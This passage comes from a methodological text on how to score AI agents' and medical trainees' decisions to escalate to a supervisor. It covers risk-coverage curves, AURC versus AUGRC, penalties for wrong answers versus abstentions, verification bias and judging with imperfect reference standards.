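In 55 of the 100 escalations, the supervisor confirmed an answer that was already right. Calling all of these unneeded would repeat the error of judging decisions by their results. For example, at a cost ratio of 4, a resident with a 60% chance of being right should call an attending who has a 90% chance. If their errors are independent, 100 such calls will on average bring 36 gains and 6 losses, and the other 58 will change nothing. A scorer who gave credit only for gains would put the resident's precision at 36%, although all 100 calls were warranted.

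Trinh and colleagues similarly write that an agent that succeeds without asking "got lucky". That is fair in HiL-Bench, whose designers removed information the agent needed, but too harsh for ordinary work, where an agent may succeed without asking because it had good reason to be 99% sure.

A call for help can also be useful when it doesn't change the answer. For example, a supervisor who confirms a trainee's plan may also teach her why it works. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and AI models decided whether to step in while a student worked on 30 brain teasers, six of which the student would have solved without help. On those six, the AI models stepped in 72% of the time without full information and never with it. People stepped in 37% of the time without full information and 40% with it, which suggests that they were considering more than whether the student would get the right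 answer. However, six questions is a very small sample, and the helpers were offering help rather than responding to a request.

Some cautious calls are still unwarranted. The scorer can identify them by using shadow answers to estimate the gain from asking across a group of similar cases, then giving the whole group the same label. Suppose 40 of the 55 confirmed answers were about small refunds, and the agent escalated no other cases of that kind. It was right all 40 times, so its true error rate on small refunds is unlikely to be above 9%, and the supervisor can't improve accuracy by more than that error rate. At a cost ratio of 10, asking would have to improve accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, so the scorer can mark those 40 escalations as unneeded. At a cost ratio of 50, a gain of two points would justify asking, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a gain of that size.

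## Risk-coverage curves and related measures for AI

AI researchers who study abstention often evaluate a model's confidence scores instead of judging whether each request for help was warranted. They have the model answer every case and give each answer a confidence score, then check whether the wrong answers have the lowest scores. If so, sending cases that score below a threshold to a supervisor can catch most of the mistakes and leave the model with cases it gets right.

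### From confidence scores to a curve

The confidence score might be a probability that the model states, a number calculated from its internal workings, or a measure of how often repeated attempts give the same answer. The tester picks a threshold, and the model keeps every case that scores at or above it. Coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on them. Lowering the threshold adds the remaining cases one at a time, most confident first, and plotting selective risk against coverage produces the risk-coverage curve.

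Suppose an agent decides ten refund requests and gets three wrong, those ranked 4th, 8th and 10th by confidence. Its selective risk is 20% at half coverage (one error in five) and 30% at full coverage. The table compares it with an equally accurate agent whose most confident mistake is at rank 1 instead of rank 4. The last two columns show generalised risk, which is the number of errors among the kept cases divided by the total number of cases, here ten.

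| Cases kept | Selective risk, errors at 4, 8, 10 | Selective risk, errors at 1, 8, 10 | Generalised risk, errors at 4, 8, 10 | Generalised risk, errors at 1, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
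| 9 | 22% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 15.3% | 33.7% | 11% | 14% |

### Two ways to average the curve

To compare many systems, researchers reduce each curve to one number. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If *R*ₖ is the selective risk when the system keeps its *k* most confident cases out of *N*, then:

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ)/*N*, where the last term is the risk at full coverage

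A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. Moving one error from rank 4 to rank 1 raises AURC from 0.153 to 0.337, although agents with these two rankings have the same error rate whenever they keep four or more cases.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to confident errors. Selective risk divides by the number of cases kept, so a single error at rank 1 counts as a risk of 100% when the system keeps one case, and AURC gives that step the same weight as the step with all ten cases. They accept selective risk as a measure at one chosen threshold. For averaging over thresholds, they propose generalised risk, which always divides by the total number of cases:

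*G*ₖ = (errors among the *k* most confident cases)/*N*

AUGRC = (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ)/*N*

In the example, AUGRC rises only from 0.11 to 0.14. An error at rank *r* adds (*N* − *r* + 1)/*N*² to AUGRC, so moving an error up one place always raises AUGRC by the same amount. In AURC, the increase is far larger near the top of the ranking. With 1,000 cases, moving an error from rank 4 to rank 1 raises AURC by as much as moving one from last place to about rank 160.

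As a result, an agent can be better in every respect that AURC is supposed to measure and still have a worse AURC. Suppose agent X errs at ranks 1 and 10, and agent Y errs at ranks 4, 5 and 6. X makes fewer errors and has a slightly better AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one had the higher confidence (50% for X, 43% for Y). Yet X has the worse AURC, at 0.303 against 0.259 for Y. Y has the lower selective risk only if the agents keep three cases or fewer, and few companies would want an agent that keeps so few. X has the better AUGRC, at 0.11 against 0.18.

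Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image datasets. On five of the six, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods ranked in the top three. In one comparison, the method with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC because of a few confident failures out of 446. Many of the images behind such failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. If a reference standard contains mistakes, a model that is confidently right about a mislabeled case will appear to have made the most heavily penalized kind of error.

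### Replies and alternatives

AUGRC has not replaced AURC. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) report the criticism of AURC but keep the measure, and show that it amounts to an error rate in which confident cases count for more. In a very large sample, an error made with more confidence than 99% of the other answers counts 4.6 times as much as the average case, and an error in the middle of the ranking about 0.7 times. The corresponding figures for AUGRC are 2 and 1. A hospital could defend the heavier weighting if nobody checks confident answers, but it should then choose the weight itself instead of accepting the one built into the formula. Zhou and colleagues also show that AURC estimates from small samples are generally biased, though the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

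AUGRC adds less information than it seems to when two systems are equally accurate. Traub and colleagues derive the identity:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

If accuracy is fixed, only AUROC can change the area under the risk-coverage curve. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this point and reports AUROC instead when comparing two confidence scores from the same predictor. In one of its tests, one score did better over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single working threshold, although neither gap was conclusive. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a policy can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet be the worse choice at 80%.

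Anyone who knows what error rate they can accept may therefore prefer a measure tied to that rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reports the coverage a system can reach at a target risk. With a target of 20%, both refund agents in the table could keep seven of the ten cases, so the move from rank 4 to rank 1 would not change this measure. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging generalised risk over only the relevant range of coverage, which would have a similar effect.

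How a scorer measures the area can also change the result. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the generalised risk curve with straight lines before measuring the area, which lowers the result by the error rate divided by 2*N*. For the refund agents, that gives 0.095 and 0.125 instead of 0.11 and 0.14. Their ranking stays the same, but rankings can change when two systems have different error rates, so a scorer should use one method throughout.

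Tied scores are a bigger problem with language models, which may state 90% or 95% confidence in nearly every answer. If the refund agent gives its top four answers the same confidence and one of them is wrong, AURC is 0.153 when the software lists the error last of the four and 0.337 when it lists it first. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk with the tied cases in random order. That makes the selective risk 25% at each of the first four steps, for an AURC of 0.228. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* averages AUGRC over all possible orders, which would give the agent 0.125 if the tester takes the simple average of the steps.

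### Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

A scoring rule can judge whether a model abstained at the right times without using a confidence score. The tester gives points for right answers, takes them away for wrong ones and gives zero for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most AI tests instead give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so a model can only gain by guessing. They propose telling the model a target confidence *t*, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns more than abstaining on average when:

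*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*

At a target of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists it as 2 in its examples, but its formula gives 3.) A wrong answer then scores four points less than a right one, while abstaining scores one point less. This is the same trade-off as a cost ratio of 4, and the threshold matches the one from Chow's rule. The penalty is always one less than the cost ratio, so a hospital with a ratio of 50 would subtract 49 points for a wrong answer.

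With a penalty of 3 per error, the refund agent with errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10 would score 7 − 9 = −2 by answering every case, which is worse than the zero it would get by always abstaining. If it answered only the seven cases it was most confident about, it would score 6 − 3 = 3.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested stated penalties on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

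The same experiment shows how the scoring rule can determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this cut Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because some of the answers it withheld were right. When the researchers stated a penalty of 1 in the prompt, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

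*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that already scores in this way. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer carries no penalty, so the implied threshold is 50% and the cost ratio is 2. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right. Its index could be anywhere from 14, if it answered all the other questions wrongly, to 57, if it declined them all. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%, so the most accurate model was not the one that most reliably declined when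 it didn't know.

### Abstaining more is not the same as following the threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting only to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated this effect from that of the rule's target in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. With that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher target lowered the rate by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule required.

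Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they did not have to estimate it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0, where the stated threshold has no effect on the decision, to 1, where the decision follows it. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their rate of abstaining on their own answers still rose by only about three points as the target went from 50% to 90%. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the target, so Moon's result may not apply to today's strongest agents. Because some models barely respond to the threshold, a tester should state several thresholds and check that coverage falls as they rise.

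One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took each model's estimate of the chance that its answer was right, corrected it using checked answers, and let ordinary code decide which answers to keep. Coverage was 46% at a target of 50%, 17% at 75%, and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this policy beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But when Moon made the correction on one set of questions and applied it to a set about less familiar facts, the policy scored worse at 75% than abstaining every time. A company that uses an external threshold needs checked answers from the kind of work its agent does.

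### What the measures leave out

AURC and AUGRC require a known correct answer for every case, including those the model would hand off. For an agent in use, this means recording the answers it would have given to the cases it handed off and later checking whether they were right. A scorer who has only the cases the agent kept can calculate selective risk at one point on the curve, but can't tell whether the cases it handed off were harder.

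Neither measure takes the supervisor into account. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), deferred images go to a radiologist and don't count as correctly diagnosed, but selective risk is the same however well the radiologist reads them. Learning to defer brings the supervisor in, and a scorer can do so with simple arithmetic. For a system with coverage *c* and generalised risk *G*, the expected cost per case, measured in escalations, is:

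(1 − *c*) + cost ratio × (*G* + supervisor's errors as a share of all cases)

At a cost ratio of 4, the refund agent with errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10 costs 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 escalations per case if it never asks. If it handles the first seven cases itself and escalates the other three, and the supervisor gets all three right, the cost is 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the supervisor gets one of the three wrong, the cost rises to 1.1 and most of the benefit of asking disappears, although the agent's selective risk is still 14%.

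The usual versions also treat every error alike. Two agents can make errors at the same ranks and have identical curves even if one refunds the wrong amount and the other closes the customer's account. Both AURC and AUGRC can weight each error by its severity, but someone has to supply the weights.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had language models supply them for 15,000 questions. The judges saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. Half of the questions had an answer, and the other half called for a refusal or a request for clarification. A right answer or a proper refusal earned one point, an unnecessary refusal lost two, and a wrong answer to question *i* lost *L*ᵢ points. A model should then answer an answerable question when:

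*p* ≥ (*L*ᵢ − 2)/(1 + *L*ᵢ)

The threshold is 50% if the penalty for an error is 5 points and 75% if it is 11. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of the 20 models, but declined only 62% of those it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and declined 92%, and it had the highest overall score (0.823, compared with 0.730 for GPT-5.6 Sol). When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning in four models, all four answered more questions correctly but also answered more of those they should have declined. *AbstentionBench* found a similar pattern in older models. The ranking depends on the AI judges' judgments of harm, which the researchers compared with people's for only a selection of questions. It also depends on the share of questions that should be declined, which was half in this test. Gemini's tendency to decline would help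 less in work where such questions are rare.

Another limitation of AURC and AUGRC is that they depend only on the order of the confidence scores. If an agent's scores all lie between 96% and 99% and its errors have the lowest scores, the ranking is perfect, but with a threshold of 75% the agent would never ask for help. Halving another agent's scores would leave its curve unchanged but make it escalate every case at that threshold. A scorer who wants to know how an agent behaves at work should report its coverage, selective risk and expected cost at the threshold the agent uses, and treat the area under the curve as a measure of how much a better threshold might achieve.

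### When an agent only asks or acts

Many agents give no confidence score, so each yields a single risk-coverage point instead of a curve. Lei and colleagues found internal confidence hard to obtain from commercial models, and asking for it might have changed how the models behaved. The main results therefore use only whether each model answered or refused.

A scorer can still compare two points by their coverage and generalised risk, which is coverage multiplied by selective risk. If the supervisor is reliable, an agent with higher coverage and lower generalised risk is better no matter how bad an error is relative to an escalation. If one agent is higher on both measures, which agent is better depends on that ratio. Suppose one agent keeps 90% of cases with a selective risk of 10%, and another keeps 70% with a risk of 5%. Their generalised risks are 9% and 3.5%. With a reliable supervisor,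 the more cautious agent is better when an error is more than about 3.6 times as bad as an escalation.

To get more points on the curve, the tester can state different penalties, if the agent responds to them, or ask the agent separately for its confidence. The agent's stated confidence may describe a policy that it doesn't follow. Moon's models answered questions only six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the target than when it was below. A curve based on stated confidence would show what someone could achieve by applying a threshold to it, but not what the models did when they decided for themselves.

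### What trainees would have to supply

A scorer could also draw a risk-coverage curve for a resident. She would need to work through a set of cases with known answers and, before getting any help, write down her plan and the probability that it is right for every case, including those that seem too easy to ask about. The scorer should let her give any probability from 0% to 100%, because a choice of "sure", "fairly sure" and "unsure" would create large groups of ties.

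Physicians' stated confidence may be a poor guide to when they need help. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013), 118 American physicians diagnosed four written cases. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Overconfidence could reduce both test requests and calls to a supervisor, though these are different kinds of request.

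These results also show why a good ranking isn't enough. If every physician had been slightly less confident about the harder cases, the cases would have been ranked largely correctly and the curve could have looked good. But a physician who asked for help only when her confidence fell below 5 out of 10 would probably not have asked about most of the cases she got wrong. The scorer therefore needs to compare stated confidence with accuracy as well as draw the curve.

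The resident should also say whether she would call the attending about each case. Suppose she gets 10 of 50 cases wrong and would call for help with 10, leaving seven errors among the 40 she handles alone. If she had instead called for help with the 10 cases she was least confident about, only four errors would have remained. Her confidence identified her errors better than her calls did, so she may need encouragement to act on her doubts more than she needs teaching about the cases. If both choices had left seven errors, the problem would be that her confidence didn't track her errors well.

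Moon made a similar comparison for language models and found that the result depended on the grader and on how the analysis treated answers that differed between prompts. For a resident, a gap of three errors in 50 cases could easily be chance, so a programme should look for the same gap in a second set of cases before acting on it. It should also exclude calls she made because of authority or a duty to notify.

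## Turning judged cases into a score

A scorer who has chosen a standard still has to decide which cases to judge and how to turn the labels into a score. The steps come in this order:

1. Sample both the cases that the trainee or agent escalated and those it handled alone.
2. Hide the outcome from the judges and, where possible, whether the trainee or agent asked for help.
3. Have the judges label each case independently.
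4. Resolve disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance.
5. Estimate precision and recall for all the cases, including those nobody reviewed.
6. Report how uncertain the estimates are.

### Sampling the cases handled alone

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and escalates 100 of them. Reviewers judge all 100 and find that 60 were warranted, so precision is 60%. They then judge a random 90 of the 900 cases the agent handled alone and find three missed escalations. Since they read one case in ten, this implies about 30 missed escalations among the 900. The agent therefore escalated 60 of the about 90 cases that warranted it, for a recall of about 67%.

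That recall figure depends heavily on the three cases. A 95% Wilson interval, a common way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, puts the number of missed escalations among the 900 between about 10 and 84, so recall could be between 42% and 85%. If the reviewers had found none, recall would have looked perfect, but about 37 escalations could still have been missed, which would make recall 62%. Finding ten missed escalations in 300 judged cases would narrow the range for recall to about 53% to 79%.

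Pooling the reviewed cases without scaling up would give a badly wrong recall of 95%, because the agent had escalated 60 of the 63 cases that reviewers found warranted. Reviewing only the escalated cases would give no recall figure. In Sharma's fraud test, someone who reviewed only the two escalated cases would have seen two good escalations and missed all 19 errors among the other 58.

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of work by concentrating on risky cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases and comparing the results by level of risk. Suppose 100 of the 900 cases involved changes to customer data. Reviewers judge all 100 and find 24 missed escalations. They then judge a random 100 of the other 800 and find one, which implies eight among the 800. The estimated total of 32 gives a recall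 of 65%, with a range of about 47% to 70%. A simple random sample of 200 containing seven missed escalations would give a range of 49% to 80%.

The reviewers have to scale up each group separately. If they treated the 25 missed escalations in 200 cases as typical of all 900, they would estimate about 112 missed escalations in total and put recall at 35%.

These ranges assume that the cases are independent, but cases from one night shift often resemble each other. If the random 90 came from nine shifts with ten cases each, and the intraclass correlation within shifts was 0.1, they would give about as much information as 47 independent cases, since 90/(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 47. Spreading the sample over many shifts reduces this problem.

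A programme that needs a single number can use the cost rule to score each mistake by how much worse it was, on average, than the better choice, and then add up the scores. Suppose an escalation counts as 1 point, an error counts as 10, and the supervisor is reliable. If the agent has a 20% chance of error in a typical missed escalation, acting alone averages 2 points and asking would have been 1, so each missed escalation adds 1 point. If it has a 2% chance of error in a typical unneeded escalation, asking is 1 point and acting alone would have averaged 0.2, so each unneeded escalation adds 0.8. The 30 missed and 40 unneeded escalations then add up to 62 points per 1,000 decisions. The uncertainty carries over, so the total could be anywhere from about 42 to 116.

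### The same gap in medicine and machine learning

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call the error behind the 95% figure partial verification bias. It occurs when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 50/55, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 100 abnormal and 400 normal scans lowers it to 57%.

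A single missed cancer can change the corrected sensitivity substantially. If the biopsies had found one cancer instead of two among people with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cancers, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

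Scaling up also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. The equivalent assumption fails for escalations if attendings review only the unescalated cases that a nurse complained about. Those cases probably include a higher proportion of missed escalations than the rest, so scaling up would overestimate the total. Attendings can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of unescalated cases.

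Using different standards for the two groups causes differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, investigators relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared later. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it had a panel judge every call but judged the cases residents handled alone only by whether harm followed. Many missed escalations cause no harm, so the hospital would not count them, and recall would look too high.

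*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names a related difficulty in machine learning. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him, so the defendants whose behaviour is known are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans, where repayment records existed only for loans that a human officer had approved. D’Amour could check applicants whom the officer had accepted and the AI system would have rejected, but not the reverse.

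For escalations, the missing information depends on the standard. Supervisors' opinions are usually missing for cases a resident handled alone, because no supervisor saw them. The results of her own plan are missing for cases she escalated, because the attending took over. Supervisors can fill the first gap by reviewing a random sample of the cases handled alone, but the second requires something like shadow answers.

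Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in how often judges release defendants. The judge who releases the most provides the most outcomes to study. A hospital could similarly study the residents who call for help least often to see how plans made without help turn out, provided their patients are similar to those of other residents.

Without further assumptions, a scorer can calculate only a range. Suppose a new agent would handle 50 cases alone that the old one escalated, and nobody can find out how its actions would have turned out. It might make anywhere from 0 to 50 errors in those cases. If one error counts as much as four escalations, the effect of switching agents could range from a gain equivalent to 50 escalations to a loss equivalent to 150. D'Amour says that Ben-Michael and colleagues have shown how to narrow such ranges by combining results from a randomised trial of two human-run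 systems.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if the recorded information accounts for which results are missing and every kind of case has some chance of having its result observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because in some cases experts always make the decision that hides the result. For example, if every resident phones for help with septic shock, reweighting the records cannot show how residents would manage it alone.

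### Hiding, labelling and adjudicating

Judges should receive the escalated and unescalated cases in one shuffled set, so they can't tell which are which. Removing every sign of a call from a chart may take some work, since a later note might begin "discussed with attending". For an agent, the tester can cut the transcript just before the question, although earlier messages may still hint at it.

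*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, warns that "strong personalities" can dominate a consensus meeting. If a third judge settles disagreements instead, that judge should not see the earlier opinions. The third physician could see them in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), and the paper states that this was "not blinded independent scoring".

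Rechecking only the cases where the label conflicts with what the resident did biases the score upward, because it can turn apparent mistakes into correct choices but leaves apparent successes unexamined. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect standard, reports that researchers usually advise against this kind of check because it produces biased results. Sending cases to a third judge because the first two disagreed with each other does not create this bias.

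Some cases will remain uncertain, and how the scorer counts them affects the result. The lung cancer study counted unresolved ratings as failures in one analysis and left them out of another. If judges find 60 of 100 escalations warranted, 30 unneeded and 10 uncertain, precision is 60% when the uncertain cases count against the agent, 67% when the scorer leaves them out, and 70% when they count in its favour. The report should give the full range.

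### When the standard makes mistakes

Suppose another agent escalates exactly the 90 of 1,000 cases that need it, so its true precision and recall are both 100%. The standard detects 80% of warranted cases and wrongly marks 10% of the rest as warranted. It therefore confirms 72 of the agent's 90 escalations, for a measured precision of 80%. It also marks as warranted 91 of the 910 cases the agent rightly handled alone, and these count as missed escalations. Measured recall is 72/(72 + 91), or 44%.

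Recall suffers most because cases that don't need help outnumber those that do by ten to one. If the standard wrongly marks even a modest share of them as needing help, it produces more apparent missed escalations than there are cases that truly need help. If it wrongly marked only 2% of the cases that don't need help, measured recall would be 80%.

An agent that escalated exactly the 163 cases marked by this standard would get a perfect score, but its true precision would be 44% and its true recall 80%. A developer who trained an agent to match the standard would teach it to make 91 unneeded escalations and miss 18 warranted ones.

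If the scorer knows the standard's error rates, simple algebra can correct for them within any group of cases:

true share warranted = (share marked − false-mark rate)/(detection rate − false-mark rate)

The correction recovers the agent's perfect record. The standard marks 80% of the agent's escalations as warranting help, so the true share is (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 100%. It marks 10% of the other cases, so the true share there is (0.1 − 0.1)/0.7, or zero.

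*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes two assumptions behind corrections of this type. The scorer must know the standard's error rates, and the standard's errors must be unrelated to those of the test being judged. A small mistake in the rates can change the result a lot. If the scorer believed the false-mark rate was 8% when it was 10%, the formula would add about 25 missed escalations that never happened, and corrected recall would be 78%. The second assumption fails when residents and attendings at one hospital overlook the same subtle signs. Their shared errors look like agreement, so the resident's score stays too high.

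A scorer can estimate an AI judge's error rates by having people label some of the same cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using these estimates to correct the score, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the main sample and the human-labelled one. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the intervals from the simple formula too wide to be useful. When AI judges compared pairs of models, the 90% intervals for how often one model won spanned 76 to 96 percentage points on average. Prediction-powered inference, which combines the human labels with the AI judge's ratings, gave much narrower intervals of 35 to 44 points, but these are still too wide to separate two similar agents.

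### Combining judges without losing their disagreements

A composite standard combines several imperfect standards by a fixed rule. The table shows how the perfect agent would score if each judge detected 80% of warranted cases, wrongly marked 10% of the rest as warranted, and made errors independently of the other judges.

| A case counts as warranted if | Warranted cases detected | Other cases wrongly marked | Measured precision | Measured recall |
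|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge says so | 80% | 10% | 80% | 44% |
| Either of two judges says so | 96% | 19% | 96% | 33% |
| Both of two judges say so | 64% | 1% | 64% | 86% |
| At least two of three judges say so | 90% | 3% | 90% | 76% |

Requiring two of three judges to agree is the best compromise here. But real judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement will usually be smaller. Counting a case when either judge wants a call may suit a hospital looking for possible missed escalations to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for grading residents.

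A latent class model estimates the unknown true label, along with each judge's error rates, from the pattern of the judges' answers. Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes and no, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: the share of warranted cases and two error rates for each judge. The model doesn't need a perfect standard, but its basic version assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. More complex versions allow for shared errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* adds that all the tests must measure the same underlying condition. Attendings who apply different cost ratios don't meet that requirement, and the model would treat their policy difference as error.

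Modelling judges' errors can still produce steadier scores than a majority vote. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each judge tends to err and gives an AI system partial credit when the right label is uncertain. When judges differed in reliability, majority voting produced less stable rankings than this method, both in simulations and on real human ratings.

A scorer can also count each case by the share of votes it received, instead of by the majority verdict. Suppose a resident escalates five cases that 10, 10, 9, 6 and 6 of ten attendings thought needed a call. She handles alone five cases that four of the ten thought needed one, and nobody wanted a call about the rest. By majority vote, her precision and recall are both 100%. By vote share, her five escalations count as 4.1 warranted ones, so her precision is 82%. The five cases she handled alone count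 as two missed escalations, so her recall is 4.1/6.1, or 67%. The lower figures reflect several debatable choices, which were not necessarily mistakes. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes versions of common measures, including AUROC, that accept such shares as labels.

Votes can be spread out because the judges are unreliable or because they have limited information about the case. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates these two causes. More or better-trained judges can reduce only the first. In the paper's study of photographs of skin conditions, at least a quarter of the cases had considerable uncertainty about the leading diagnosis, and an AI model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible answers the researchers used. Grouping the 419 conditions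 into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but the risk level, which affects whether an app should tell someone to see a specialist, remained doubtful in many cases.

Forcing judges to choose one answer can also create disagreement. An attending who thinks both calling and waiting were reasonable may pick one more or less arbitrarily. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues recommend letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five AI models as judges of toxic comments, the usual forced-choice method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. For escalations, the form could offer "call", "act alone" and "either is reasonable".

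### When experts disagree, weak systems look strong

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertain labels can hide large differences in ability. The study used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had already labelled, and counted the majority label as correct. Three other radiologists and four AI models from Google and OpenAI then read the same images. The researchers compared the results at different levels of agreement among the original five.

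The clearest example was spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as Ask-F1 does.

| Agreement among the five radiologists | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
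| All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The models appeared slightly better than the human experts on images that split the original radiologists, but were 22 points worse on images where all five agreed. Elangovan and colleagues explain this with the analogy of a biased coin. If only 60% of experts choose the majority answer, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing between two options.

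The results for enlarged hearts need more caution. Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by only 2 points overall but by 35 points on the 162 images where all five agreed. Only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so the larger gap depends on very few cases.

The coin model also gives a benchmark for scoring escalations. Suppose 10% of cases warrant a call by majority vote, and a good attending matches the majority 90% of the time. Out of 100 cases, she would flag 9 of the 10 warranted ones and 9 of the other 90, so her measured precision would be only 50%. A resident with 50% precision might be doing as well as an experienced doctor. The scorer should ask at least one attending who did not help set the labels to judge the same cases, then report that attending's precision and recall beside the resident's.

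Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, with the number of judges, the number of cases and the share of positive cases in each group. They also point out that a tie-breaking third judge does not make the answer certain, because a different judge might have broken the tie the other way. Scorers of escalations should follow this advice but keep the contested cases. A resident who calls whenever the judges unanimously agree that a call was warranted may still handle borderline cases badly, and those cases are a large part of deference.

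### Choosing a standard for the setting

| Setting | Main standard | Second standard | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer exists and the tester can withhold information | Built-in need for help, with complete cases as controls | Supervisors' view of questions the tester did not plan for | The agent learns to expect gaps |
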